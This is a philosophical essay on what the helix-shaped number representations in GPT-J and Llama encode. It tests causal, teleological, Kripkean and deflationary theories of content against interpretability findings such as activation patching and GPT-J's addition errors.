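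The description "odd, with remainder 2 when divided by 5" fits equally well, and the result depends on how one reads the theory. If the conditions concern numbers, the position means both, because every number that fits one description fits the other. If they concern properties, and these are two different properties, the position means neither, because breaking either link would break the other and the dependence runs both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar result for jade. When nobody could tell jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one of them from causing a thought would have stopped the other too, so on Fodor's theory the thought was about neither mineral.

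The theory also has trouble with mistakes in GPT-J. Suppose training had left 47 at the point for 37. This would count as a mistake only if 47 led there because 37 does, but the two tokens have separate rows in the embedding matrix, so neither link depends on the other. The point would therefore mean "37 or 47", the kind of answer Fodor designed the theory to avoid. The tokens may have ended up together because they occur in similar texts, but the theory excludes facts about how the links arose.

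Patching raises another difficulty, because a researcher can put GPT-J at the point for 37 when the text contains no number, and could still do so if the token 37 produced a different activation. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa made this objection about electrodes. An electrode could presumably trigger almost any brain state without involving the things the state is about, so hardly any state would meet Fodor's conditions. One could reply that only ordinary causes count, but would then have to say which causes are ordinary without mentioning what the state means.

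Critics also ask why such dependences would exist unless the meanings were already there to produce them. Fodor thought it was enough to consider hypothetical cases in which his conditions hold. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that one must also ask whether the laws actually depend on each other in this way. We can check this in a language model by editing the table, and the links between number tokens and positions don't seem to have the structure Fodor needs.

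### The function of indicating

Teleological theories hold that a state's content depends partly on its function. Most of their supporters say that a thing's function is what earlier things of its type were selected for. For example, a heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that a gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from doing so. Likewise, a state can have the function of registering something and sometimes fail to do so, so these theories allow for mistakes.

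In Dretske's theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates a condition if the condition holds and has probability 1 given the state and normal background circumstances. On an ideal helix, the position at 0.7 of a turn on the circle of period 10 indicates that the number ends in 7, is odd, and leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. It doesn't indicate that the number is 37, because the probability of 37 given this position is only 1 in 10 if all the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally likely.

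A state can indicate several things, and on Dretske's account its function determines which of them it represents. A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people can use it to measure either. It is a thermometer if its function is to measure temperature. Nobody assigned a function to GPT-J's circles, so Dretske would have to find one in how GPT-J learned.

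### What did training reward?

Very different training can produce the same periodic code. Fu and colleagues found separable last digits both in transformers trained on ordinary text and in those trained only on long additions. When they redrew the numbers in the training text at random, they found the Fourier peaks but not separable last digits.

On Dretske's theory, the waves in these models may have different contents even where their spectra look alike. With random numbers, training could reward only information about how common each number is, so the wave of period 10 can't have the function of indicating last digits. In the addition models, training rewarded the last digit directly, because the answer depends on it. Dretske's theory therefore has an advantage over theories based only on shape, which would have to treat the peaks alike.

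GPT-J is harder to judge because it learned from many kinds of text. Training on house numbers along one side of a street might reward it for tracking parity, and training on lists that go up in tens might reward it for tracking last digits. The period-2 component could then have the function of indicating parity, and the period-10 circle that of indicating the last digit. A researcher could test this by training a small model from scratch and recording which texts strengthened each component. But the researcher could not tell from this record whether training rewarded "ends in 7" or "odd, with remainder 2 when divided by 5", because both would reduce the prediction error by the same amount on every text.

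It is also unclear whether training rewarded GPT-J for anything about quantities. Training rewarded the model for predicting the next token, even when that token was the wrong answer to a sum. The helix's function might therefore be to indicate which numerals people tend to write. Most written sums are presumably correct, so this description and the one about quantities would fit nearly all the same texts.

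The function of a part of a model can also change. A penguin's flippers evolved from wings but are no longer for flying, and because of cases like this, some philosophers assign functions by recent selection. If someone trained GPT-J further on addition alone, a circle that once helped to predict prices or dates might acquire the function of indicating last digits in sums.

### Can gradient training give a state a function?

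All of this assumes that training can confer functions, which isn't obvious. Several philosophers have extended selection beyond evolution, with Dretske appealing to conditioning and David Papineau to learning. Justin Garson argues that things can acquire functions without reproducing, as long as some persist and others don't because of what they do. This would cover a brain that keeps some connections and loses others.

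Language models learn by gradient training, which doesn't closely resemble any of these. Each training step calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction error, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Training adjusts a single set of parameters, rather than trying out rival sets and discarding the worse ones. If selection requires variants to choose between, gradient training is not selection.

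However, selection matters to these theories because it explains why something is there by what it does. Gradient training supports the same kind of explanation. If a circle of period 10 helps to predict text, training strengthens it for that reason. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) counts learning with feedback as a source of functions, alongside natural selection and contributions to an organism's survival. If conditioning can confer functions, it is hard to see why gradient training couldn't.

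Gradient training is in one respect a better source of functions than evolution, because it adjusts every parameter in the network. Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape individual mental states, since brains are so plastic and differ so much from one another.

Still, some regularities in a trained network may be by-products that never helped it make predictions. Interventions give some evidence that the helix is not a by-product, but they show what GPT-J uses now, not why training produced the helix.

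### Cause or use?

Teleological theories also differ on whether content depends on what produces a state or on what uses it. Neander emphasises production. According to the review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, she holds that perceptual states must normally be causally sensitive to what they represent. When a toad snaps at a fly, its visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what its visual system responds to.

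When GPT-J looks up the token 37, it responds to which vocabulary entry it received. It doesn't receive the character 7 separately, and the farmer's 37 sheep affect it only through the token. On a view like Neander's, the whole activation would represent a particular token, and the position on the circle of period 10 would represent "one of the tokens 7, 17, 27 and so on". This excludes quantity, at least for activations on input tokens. In month questions, however, Llama-3.1-8B computes a sum such as 14 although the token for 14 never appears in the text. The resulting state responds to any combination of inputs that adds up to 14, so it could represent the sum.

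Shea objects that contents limited to what a system can tell apart are bad at explaining failure. If a toad moved to a place full of small, dark, moving things that weren't food, its visual states would all be correct and it would still go hungry. Similarly, if GPT-J mapped 47 to the point for 37, the activation would correctly represent "37 or 47" and GPT-J would still get its sums wrong. Neander answers that these are the contents scientists need to explain how toads process information. Shea thinks they explain how the toad tracks its prey, which is a different question from why its behaviour succeeds.

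Millikan's theory emphasizes how a representation is used. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line up with magnetic north. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain that following these magnets takes the bacteria away from oxygen-rich water, which is poisonous to them. Oxygen doesn't affect where the magnets point, but their direction is useful to the bacteria only if it leads away from oxygen. On Millikan's theory, the magnets' direction therefore represents the direction away from oxygen.

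*Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to vervet monkeys, which climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means "leopard" and the second means "eagle" because climbing would help the monkeys survive a leopard and looking up would help them survive an eagle.

In GPT-J, the consumers are the later layers. When they complete "37 + 5 =" with 42, the answer is correct only if the first number was 37. If it was 47, the answer should have been 52, and if it was 137, it should have been 142. For a consumer that writes the whole answer, Millikan's theory therefore selects the number itself over parity, the last digit and n mod 100. It doesn't exclude the number's logarithm or a list of its digits, since these would have the right values in exactly the same cases.

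Smaller consumers give different results. If a group of neurons uses only the circle of period 10 to help produce the answer's last digit, it succeeds as long as the first number ends in 7. Llama's state for 14 leads to "February" in month questions, which is correct whether the sum is 2, 14 or 26. For the layers that turn sums into months, this state would represent only that the sum leaves remainder 2 when divided by 12, while for the layers that write the answer to an addition problem, it would represent 14.

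Papineau used to accept that, outside the system of beliefs and desires, several consumers can have an equal claim to determine the content, which may then be quite indeterminate. Shea reports that Papineau now adopts Neander's suggestion that only a component's specific function matters, which is what it does by itself. This would favour the last digit for neurons that use only the circle of period 10. It is less helpful for GPT-J's whole activation, because researchers don't yet know how to divide its later layers into components with separate functions.

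Millikan has a good reply to ordinary cases in which two properties always occur together. A frog survives because the flies it eats are nutritious, not because they are black. But no similar difference separates the last digit from the pair of remainders, because they explain a correct sum equally well.

### What explains success at the task?

In Shea's theory, what a state represents depends on the system's function and on a correlation or shared structure with the world. A system has what he calls a task function if it reliably produces an outcome in varied circumstances, and if selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised that outcome. In the correlational case, a state represents the variable whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

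Shea discusses an experiment in which monkeys earned juice by judging either the main colour or the main direction of a cloud of moving dots. Some states in a monkey's prefrontal cortex correlate with both the colour of the dots and activity in its visual areas. The correlation with visual areas explains the monkey's success only if we add that those areas track the dots, so on his theory the states represent the colour of the dots. Similarly, a correlation between the helix and rows of GPT-J's vocabulary explains correct sums only if we add which numbers the rows belong to, which favours the view that the helix represents the number rather than the vocabulary entry. Shea also doesn't require a state's content to be among its causes, so his theory avoids the problem that the number 37 can't cause anything.

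The table shows the theory applied to three tasks, assuming that the later layers use the component best suited to each task. The interventions on GPT-J have not established that they do.

| Task | Correlation that directly explains success | Rivals excluded | Rivals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the last digit of 37 + 5 | Circle of period 10 with the last digit | Parity alone; n mod 5 alone | Parity and n mod 5 together |
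| Say whether 37 is more than 52 | Linear component with size | Parity; last digit | The logarithm of size; n mod 100 if all the numbers are below 100 |
| Say whether 37 is odd | Period-2 component with parity | Size; n mod 5 | "Ends in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9" |

The variable that a manifold encodes seems to depend on the task, even when the activation is the same. Suppose two texts read "37. Is this number odd?" and "37. Is this number more than 52?" GPT-J computes the same activation on 37 in both, because the question comes later. If content depended on the question, the activation would represent nothing definite until the question came. Shea's theory avoids this problem because it bases a state's function on how states of that type have been useful in the past, not on how a state is used on one occasion.

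Shea discusses a similar case in people. A system in the parietal cortex registers roughly how many things someone has seen or heard, whether they are dots, tones or flashes. Shea argues that the system's state represents number in every experiment, rather than a number of dots in one and a number of tones in another, and that another state keeps track of what kind of thing it is. This better explains how people can judge whether there were more tones than dots.

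Llama's sums are similar, since the model uses the same state for 14 in calendar questions, clock questions and plain addition. Shea's reasoning therefore favours a single content, the sum, whereas Millikan's theory gives different contents for different consumers. Shea's reasoning doesn't rule out n mod 100, because patching the state sometimes produces 114. If GPT-J uses the activation on 37 for sums, comparisons and parity questions, the best single content for the whole activation is probably the number itself.

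But Shea also accepts that one state can have two contents. When an animal moves, the same signal can be a command to its muscles to move forward and a report to its balance reflex that it is already moving. The signal has a different content for each use because the two uses depend on different information. GPT-J's activation for a number would be like this if one set of later layers used only the number's size, another used only its parity, and no part of the model combined them. So to decide whether the activation has one content or several, we need to know how the later layers process it.

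Shea's theory can also distinguish the last digit from the pair of remainders. He expects different states to have different contents if later processing treats them differently. If the later layers use the period-2 component and the period-5 circle separately, these represent parity and n mod 5, and the period-10 circle represents the last digit. Odd and even positions alternate on that circle, so no direction in its plane separates them, and parity can't vary as a separate dimension. In the prism that Bai and colleagues found, parity does have its own direction, and "odd, with remainder 2" describes the state better. The theory can therefore match each description to a different part or arrangement of the activations, although both are true of the same numbers.

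Contents also have to fit together across a calculation. An account of how GPT-J adds can use last digits throughout or remainders throughout, but one that starts with last digits and ends with remainders needs an extra step to convert them. Shea makes the same point about the monkeys, whose states for colour and for the current task each allow slightly different descriptions, but only matching descriptions explain why the monkey gets juice.

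### Using a structure

Shea also lets a match in structure fix content, as long as the system uses the match. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus are each active when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat plans a route, cells for nearby places are active together, and the rat relies on this correspondence to find short routes. One could match the same cells to countless other structures, but those matches don't fix content because the rat doesn't use them.

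Kantamneni and Tegmark's proposal that GPT-J adds by rotating circles in its activations would be a case of this kind. If it is correct, a 180-degree turn on the circle of period 10 corresponds to adding 5, and GPT-J gets sums right because rotation matches addition in this way. The order of the number names in an alphabetical list would not help explain why the sums are right.

Requiring the match to support addition also rules out all but two of the twenty distance-preserving ways to label the ten positions. If adding two numbers means adding their angles, 0 must be at angle zero, because adding 0 changes nothing. Neighbouring digits must also be 36 degrees apart, which leaves the usual labelling and its mirror image, in which, for example, 3 and 7 swap places. The correlation with the input tokens then rules out the mirror image.

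This doesn't help choose between the last digit and the pair of remainders, because adding pairs has the same structure as adding last digits. The rotation is also still a proposal.

Critics could say that Shea's theory, like the others, isn't precise enough. A commenter on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* argues that the relations these theories rely on connect mental states to undetached cow parts just as well as to cows. Shea replies that we should expect some indeterminacy in simple systems. A frog's brain doesn't have the machinery to distinguish "flying insect" from "flying nutritious object", so a theory that assigned it only one of these contents would be too specific. He sets aside conscious states and ordinary beliefs, and expects contents to become more definite as systems have more interacting parts.

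Landau and Keren recommend Shea's approach for language models and take it to stress a representation's consumers. That emphasis is closer to Millikan's view, since Shea argues that content doesn't require a special consumer. A researcher who applies Shea's approach to GPT-J therefore doesn't have to decide which of the later layers is the consumer, but does have to explain how all the parts work together to produce correct answers.

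### A network without a history

Theories that base functions on past evolution or learning face an objection from Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of a human being. Swampman would behave just like the original, but he has no such history, so on these theories his thoughts would at first be about nothing.

Suppose, similarly, that a programmer fills a new network with random parameters that happen to match GPT-J's exactly. The new network would have the same helix, and every probe and intervention would give the same results. But if content depends on training history, its helix would encode nothing. In that case, experiments on activations couldn't settle what a helix encodes without some knowledge of how the network got its parameters.

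Many people find it more natural to say the two networks encode the same thing, since the same explanation of how they add applies to both. Shea replies that, for simple systems, only history makes one outcome a success and another a failure. He imagines two creatures that came into existence by accident. One reliably catches moving objects, and the other reliably reaches slightly to one side, so the objects glance off its hand. Because the second creature has no history, we have no reason to say it is trying to catch them and failing.

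The same applies to a network that arose by accident and always answers one more than the correct sum. It could be bad at addition, or good at adding the numbers and then adding one. We could grade its answers by the rules of arithmetic, but that standard would come from us. The text GPT-J learned from provides its own standard, but that standard rewards likely answers, which are not always correct.

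Landau and Keren note that, on Shea's view, an accidental system can acquire contents once it starts to learn from feedback and its successful behaviour becomes stable. They conclude that language models don't need an evolutionary past to have contents. This seems right for GPT-J, which has a long training history. It is less clear for the accidental network, because language models usually keep the same parameters while people use them, so it would learn nothing from answering questions. It might still acquire a function if people kept it because it was good at sums, since Shea allows that someone can give a system a function by adopting it for a purpose. On that view, its helix could start to encode numbers without any change in its activations.

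## If several variables survive every test, is there a fact about which is encoded?

When the evidence doesn't settle which of two ascriptions is correct, there may be a fact that nobody has found yet, or there may be no fact to find. Philosophers call the first situation underdetermination and the second indeterminacy. Quine's example of indeterminacy was whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

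The helix probably has examples of both underdetermination and indeterminacy. The interventions so far don't show whether GPT-J's later layers get a sum's last digit from the circle of period 10, or from parity and the circle of period 5. This is underdetermination, because the two accounts predict different answers when a researcher gives the components conflicting values. Suppose that experiment showed that only the circle of period 10 matters. One could still ask whether the position at 0.7 of a turn means "ends in 7" or "odd, with remainder 2 when divided by 5". No number, edit or training text would favour either reading, so if these are two different contents, it is indeterminate which one the position encodes.

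### Plus and quus

The best-known argument that facts about use leave meaning open comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with an example from arithmetic. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

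x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus. If she meant quus, she should answer 5 to stay consistent with her past use. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, then asks which fact makes it true that she meant plus. It doesn't help to say that she learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

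Similarly, data on the numbers from 0 to 99 can't show whether the helix encodes n or n mod 100, since the two are equal throughout that range. But n mod 100 is a much less strange alternative than quus. A two-digit counter that rolls over from 99 to 0 shows n mod 100, and Llama's state for a sum sometimes behaves as if it followed n mod 100 too.

This weakens one popular reply to Kripke. The philosopher David Lewis argued that plus is a more natural thing to mean than quus, which is "worse by a disjunction" because its rule changes at 57. Paul Boghossian objected that he could see no single notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Even if there is one, it would help little with the helix, because going from 99 back to 0 is an exception to the rule on a line but an ordinary step on a circle.

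### What GPT-J does with 137

Another reply is that the woman's dispositions settle what she meant, because she would have answered 125 all along. We have to guess what a person would say about sums she has never done, but a researcher can test GPT-J by entering larger numbers.

GPT-J's answers rule out one rival variable, the sum mod 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which 5,050 come to less than 100. A model that gave every sum mod 100 would be right on only those 50.5%, but GPT-J was right on 80.5%, so at least 3,000 of its correct answers must have had three digits. The sum mod 200 still fits, since no sum in the test was above 198.

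The activations on the input numbers are harder to interpret. If the curve for 0 to 99 encoded n mod 100 everywhere, the position should jump back at 100, 200 and 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark report a jump only at 100, which suggests a second curve for three-digit numbers. In this respect GPT-J is like someone who means quus, following one rule up to 99 and another from 100 on.

This doesn't settle what the point for 37 encodes. GPT-J may have two formats for one variable, the number, as a newspaper may spell out "seven" but print "137". Or the first curve may encode something defined only below 100, in which case "n" and "n mod 100" are two names for the same thing. The answer depends on whether later layers treat the two curves as parts of one series.

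A researcher could test part of this by extending the helix formula to 137, which shifts the linear component 100 steps from its value at 37 and leaves the circular components unchanged. Patching this point into "37 + 5" should push the answer towards 142 if later layers use the linear component as size, and leave it at 42 if they rely on the circles. But no token puts GPT-J in that state, so the result might tell us little about what its activations normally encode.

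Philosophers have argued over a similar step. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there, so perhaps people also have dispositions to answer sums too large for them. Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same there as here, while a person would need a far larger brain to do those sums, and what she would do with that brain doesn't show what she is disposed to do now. The extended helix falls between these cases, because GPT-J's parameters stay the same but it is given an activation it never produces by itself.

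Another problem with dispositions is that they include the disposition to make mistakes. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. If we define a function g as whatever GPT-J answers, GPT-J computes g perfectly. To say that it adds imperfectly, we need a standard that doesn't come from its answers.

Jared Warren has suggested counting only what people are disposed to say in normal situations, when they are not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that "normal" can be defined to exclude every quus-like function without mentioning what the speaker means. The suggestion fails for a simpler reason with GPT-J, which made its mistakes in ordinary runs, where there was no exhaustion or other impairment that would exclude them.

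### An evaluation based on Kripke's argument

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, apply the argument to language model testing. A model's training text is a finite history of use, and a benchmark is another finite sample. They conclude that high scores on both don't establish that the model has learned a rule. They propose testing instead for abstraction (forming a general function from an example) and recursion (applying a procedure to its own output).

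The abstraction test used 214 pairs of school word problems. The two problems in each pair had the same structure but different stories and numbers. A model first wrote a formula for one problem, such as (a − b − c)d for the income from selling the eggs left over each day, and then used its own formula to solve the other. When two Qwen3 models solved problems directly, the larger scored 91.6% and the smaller 90.2%. When they used their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. The larger model wrote a correct formula for 191 of the problems. It then solved 181 of these with ordinary numbers but only 90 with very large ones.

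In the recursion test, ten models had to add two numbers digit by digit using a given rule and show every step. The larger Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers. Even with five digits, it had all the steps right in only 24 of its 90 correct answers.

This last result is good evidence that a correct sum doesn't show which procedure produced it. The low scores on long numbers are harder to interpret, since people who know how to add also make mistakes in 35-digit sums. Barman and colleagues argue that someone who has the rule should get worse gradually, whereas the accuracy of models trained on addition collapses just beyond the lengths they have seen. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the models they tested are well behind the strongest current systems.

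Such tests can reduce underdetermination by excluding particular rivals, but they can't refute Kripke's sceptic, who could reinterpret the minus sign in a model's formula as easily as the woman's "plus". They also examine only what models write, so they can't show which variable an activation encodes.

Kripke's solution was that an answer counts as correct because a community upholds it by correcting its members. Barman and colleagues reply that a benchmark is only a fixed record of such judgments. The solution fits the helix even less well, because people correct answers, and they correct an activation's position only indirectly, through training.

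### One correct answer

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have defended at least four views about what to say when several variables survive every test. On one view, only one of the variables is encoded, and finer tests would show which. Fodor held that a state's content is as real as anything else about it and depends on facts that don't involve meaning. Many interpretability researchers assume something similar. Williams and colleagues quote a review of the field that describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features".

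The view that there is a fact about which variable is encoded explains how a state can be mistaken, since a state can be wrong only if something definite would make it right. It also has some successes. For example, Gurnee and colleagues separated a line's character count from the number of characters remaining by varying the line width.

No test can separate "ends in 7" from "odd, with remainder 2 when divided by 5", which is a difficulty for the view that exactly one variable is encoded. A defender can reply that these are the same content in two notations, so there is nothing left to find. The view then survives, but its answer is unique only up to a choice of notation.

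The reply doesn't help with a related problem in sparse autoencoders, the small networks researchers often train to describe each activation with a few features from a large set. Depending on the settings, one feature may split into several narrower ones, and there is no agreed way to say which set is right. The method may be poor and a correct set may exist, but anyone who thinks so needs to explain what would make a set correct, other than being useful.

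### Several answers, depending on the use

On the second view, the helix encodes different variables for different consumers or tasks. Millikan's theory implies this, and Shea accepts it for some states. If the model placed 47 at the point for 37, the activation would be correct for neurons that supply only the last digit but wrong for layers that write the whole answer.

Williams and colleagues defend the related view that there is more than one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these is the only real level. Similarly, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether researchers want to control its outputs or understand how it generalises. This dependence on researchers' aims is separate from the dependence on consumers, which is a fact about GPT-J, and someone could accept either without the other.

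If each neuron that reads the helix counts as a consumer, the helix could have so many contents that the word means little. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J could complete 80% of its addition prompts with only 4,587 of its neurons working normally, so the helix might have thousands of contents. In practice there would be far fewer, because the neurons' inputs mostly repeat with the same four periods. But they model each neuron as a mixture of periods, and it is unclear what single variable such a neuron uses.

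### Only the structure

The third view is that the circle encodes only a position in a cycle of ten, and that "last digit" is a name we add. The last digit and the pair of remainders would then both fit because they have the same structure. Donald Davidson similarly compared rival translations of a person's words to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which capture the same relations among temperatures with different numbers.

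But the structure alone doesn't determine which digit each position encodes. Suppose GPT-J adds by rotation, so that positions at 0.7 and 0.5 of a turn lead to one at 0.2. With the usual labels, this is 7 + 5 = 12, which ends in 2. If we multiply every label by 3 and keep the last digit, the same rotation becomes 1 + 5 = 6, which is also correct. Multiplying by 7 or 9 works too. So four labellings fit every addition, and each puts 7 at a different position.

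If a model also used these positions to multiply, we could rule out three of the four variables. For example, multiplying the labels by 3 would turn 1 × 1 = 1 into 3 × 3 = 3, which is false. There is no good evidence that GPT-J multiplies this way.

A defender can reply that the tokens 7, 17 and 27 all lead to the position at 0.7, which settles the labels. This is a good reply, but it relies on how the circle is connected to the rest of GPT-J and to the text. If those connections help determine what the circle encodes, then it encodes more than a place in an abstract cycle. Otherwise, the same circle in another model could equally stand for the days of a ten-day week.

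### A gloss chosen for a purpose

The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, argues that internal states are real but that their contents are a gloss, meaning an informal description that helps to explain something. She illustrates this with an adding machine, in which only the physical states have causal effects. The machine computes addition if we can match those states to numbers so that, whenever the states for n and m cause a third state, the third matches n + m.

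On Egan's account, when several descriptions of a state fit, our purposes settle which one to use. Someone explaining the frog's place in its environment may say that its state represents a fly, while someone explaining how its eyes work may prefer "small dark moving thing". In the same way, a researcher could describe the helix in terms of last digits when explaining correct sums, and in terms of parity when explaining why GPT-J can tell odd numbers from even ones. But not every description is allowed. She says that we could interpret a system's states as share prices only if they tracked the market.

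Several critics doubt that Egan can confine the gloss to content. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, notes that if content is a gloss and helps determine which computation a system performs, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Egan answers that the computation involves only mathematical contents, such as the numbers in the adding machine, and that a description such as "fly" comes later. This answer works less well for the helix, where all the rival contents are mathematical. *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that these contents are not determinate either.

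In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan accepts that mathematical contents also have a pragmatic basis. She sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector, as long as the description captures how the mechanism works. This is convincing for the last digit and the pair of remainders, which capture the same mechanism equally well. It is less convincing for n and n mod 100. If later layers would treat 137 and 37 differently, only one of these descriptions captures the mechanism, whatever our purposes are.

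### Harmless and consequential rivalry

Daniel Dennett's view is close to Egan's, but he makes the answer depend more on the data. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item. GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 contain 409,600 values, and the helix formula replaces them with the 36,864 values in C, plus whatever it takes to list the errors. By this standard the helix is probably a real pattern. But nine principal components fit more closely and give a description almost as short, with 900 extra values for the numbers' positions along the components, so more than one pattern can be real in the same data.

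Dennett thinks Davidson's comparison with temperature scales makes the choice between rival interpretations look too harmless. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree on most of what she will do, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones doesn't. Over the years, each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and each dismisses their own errors as noise. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs, even though the choice matters a great deal.

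The difference between the two comparisons gives a practical test. The choice between two descriptions doesn't matter if a fixed rule translates each into the other without changing any prediction, including predictions about edited activations. Otherwise the choice matters, and it is usually worth running an experiment to decide between them.

| Rival claims about the helix | Do the predictions differ? |
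|---|---|
| A position means "ends in 7"; it means "odd, with remainder 2" | No |
| One part holds the last digit; separate parts hold parity and n mod 5 | Yes, when a researcher changes only one part |
| A point stands for n; it stands for log₁₀(n + 1) | No |
| GPT-J spaces numbers evenly; it spaces them logarithmically | Yes, about which numbers it confuses |
| The code for 0 to 99 follows n; it follows n mod 100 | Yes, if later layers use that code for larger numbers |

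The first two rows involve the same variables, as do the third and fourth. Mathematically equivalent descriptions stop being equivalent once someone adds a claim about how the model stores or spaces the values. For instance, if GPT-J spaces numbers evenly on a logarithmic scale, the step from 12 to 13 is about seven times as long as the step from 92 to 93, so it should confuse 92 and 93 more often than 12 and 13.

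A stable disagreement like that between Brown and Jones seems less likely for GPT-J, because researchers can look inside it. Dennett also describes two people who agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, and he says there is no answer to which of them is right. Suppose GPT-J answers 115 to 68 + 57. One person could say its state encoded 125 and the later layers misread it, while another could say the state already encoded 115.

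Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence on whether GPT-J's addition errors arise in its state or in later layers. If the errors came from failing to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the units digits add up to more than 10, and they aren't. The logits for possible answers also rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer score highly. This suggests the errors arise in the later layers, although it doesn't exclude other faults in the state.

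The choice can also matter to people who build tools on these findings. Someone might fit a decoder to Llama's states for sums from 0 to 99, to check whether the sum the model reports matches the one it computed. If those states follow n mod 100, the decoder will read 114 as 14 and raise false alarms. Describing the units position as "parity and remainder mod 5" instead of "the last digit" would not change the decoder's output.
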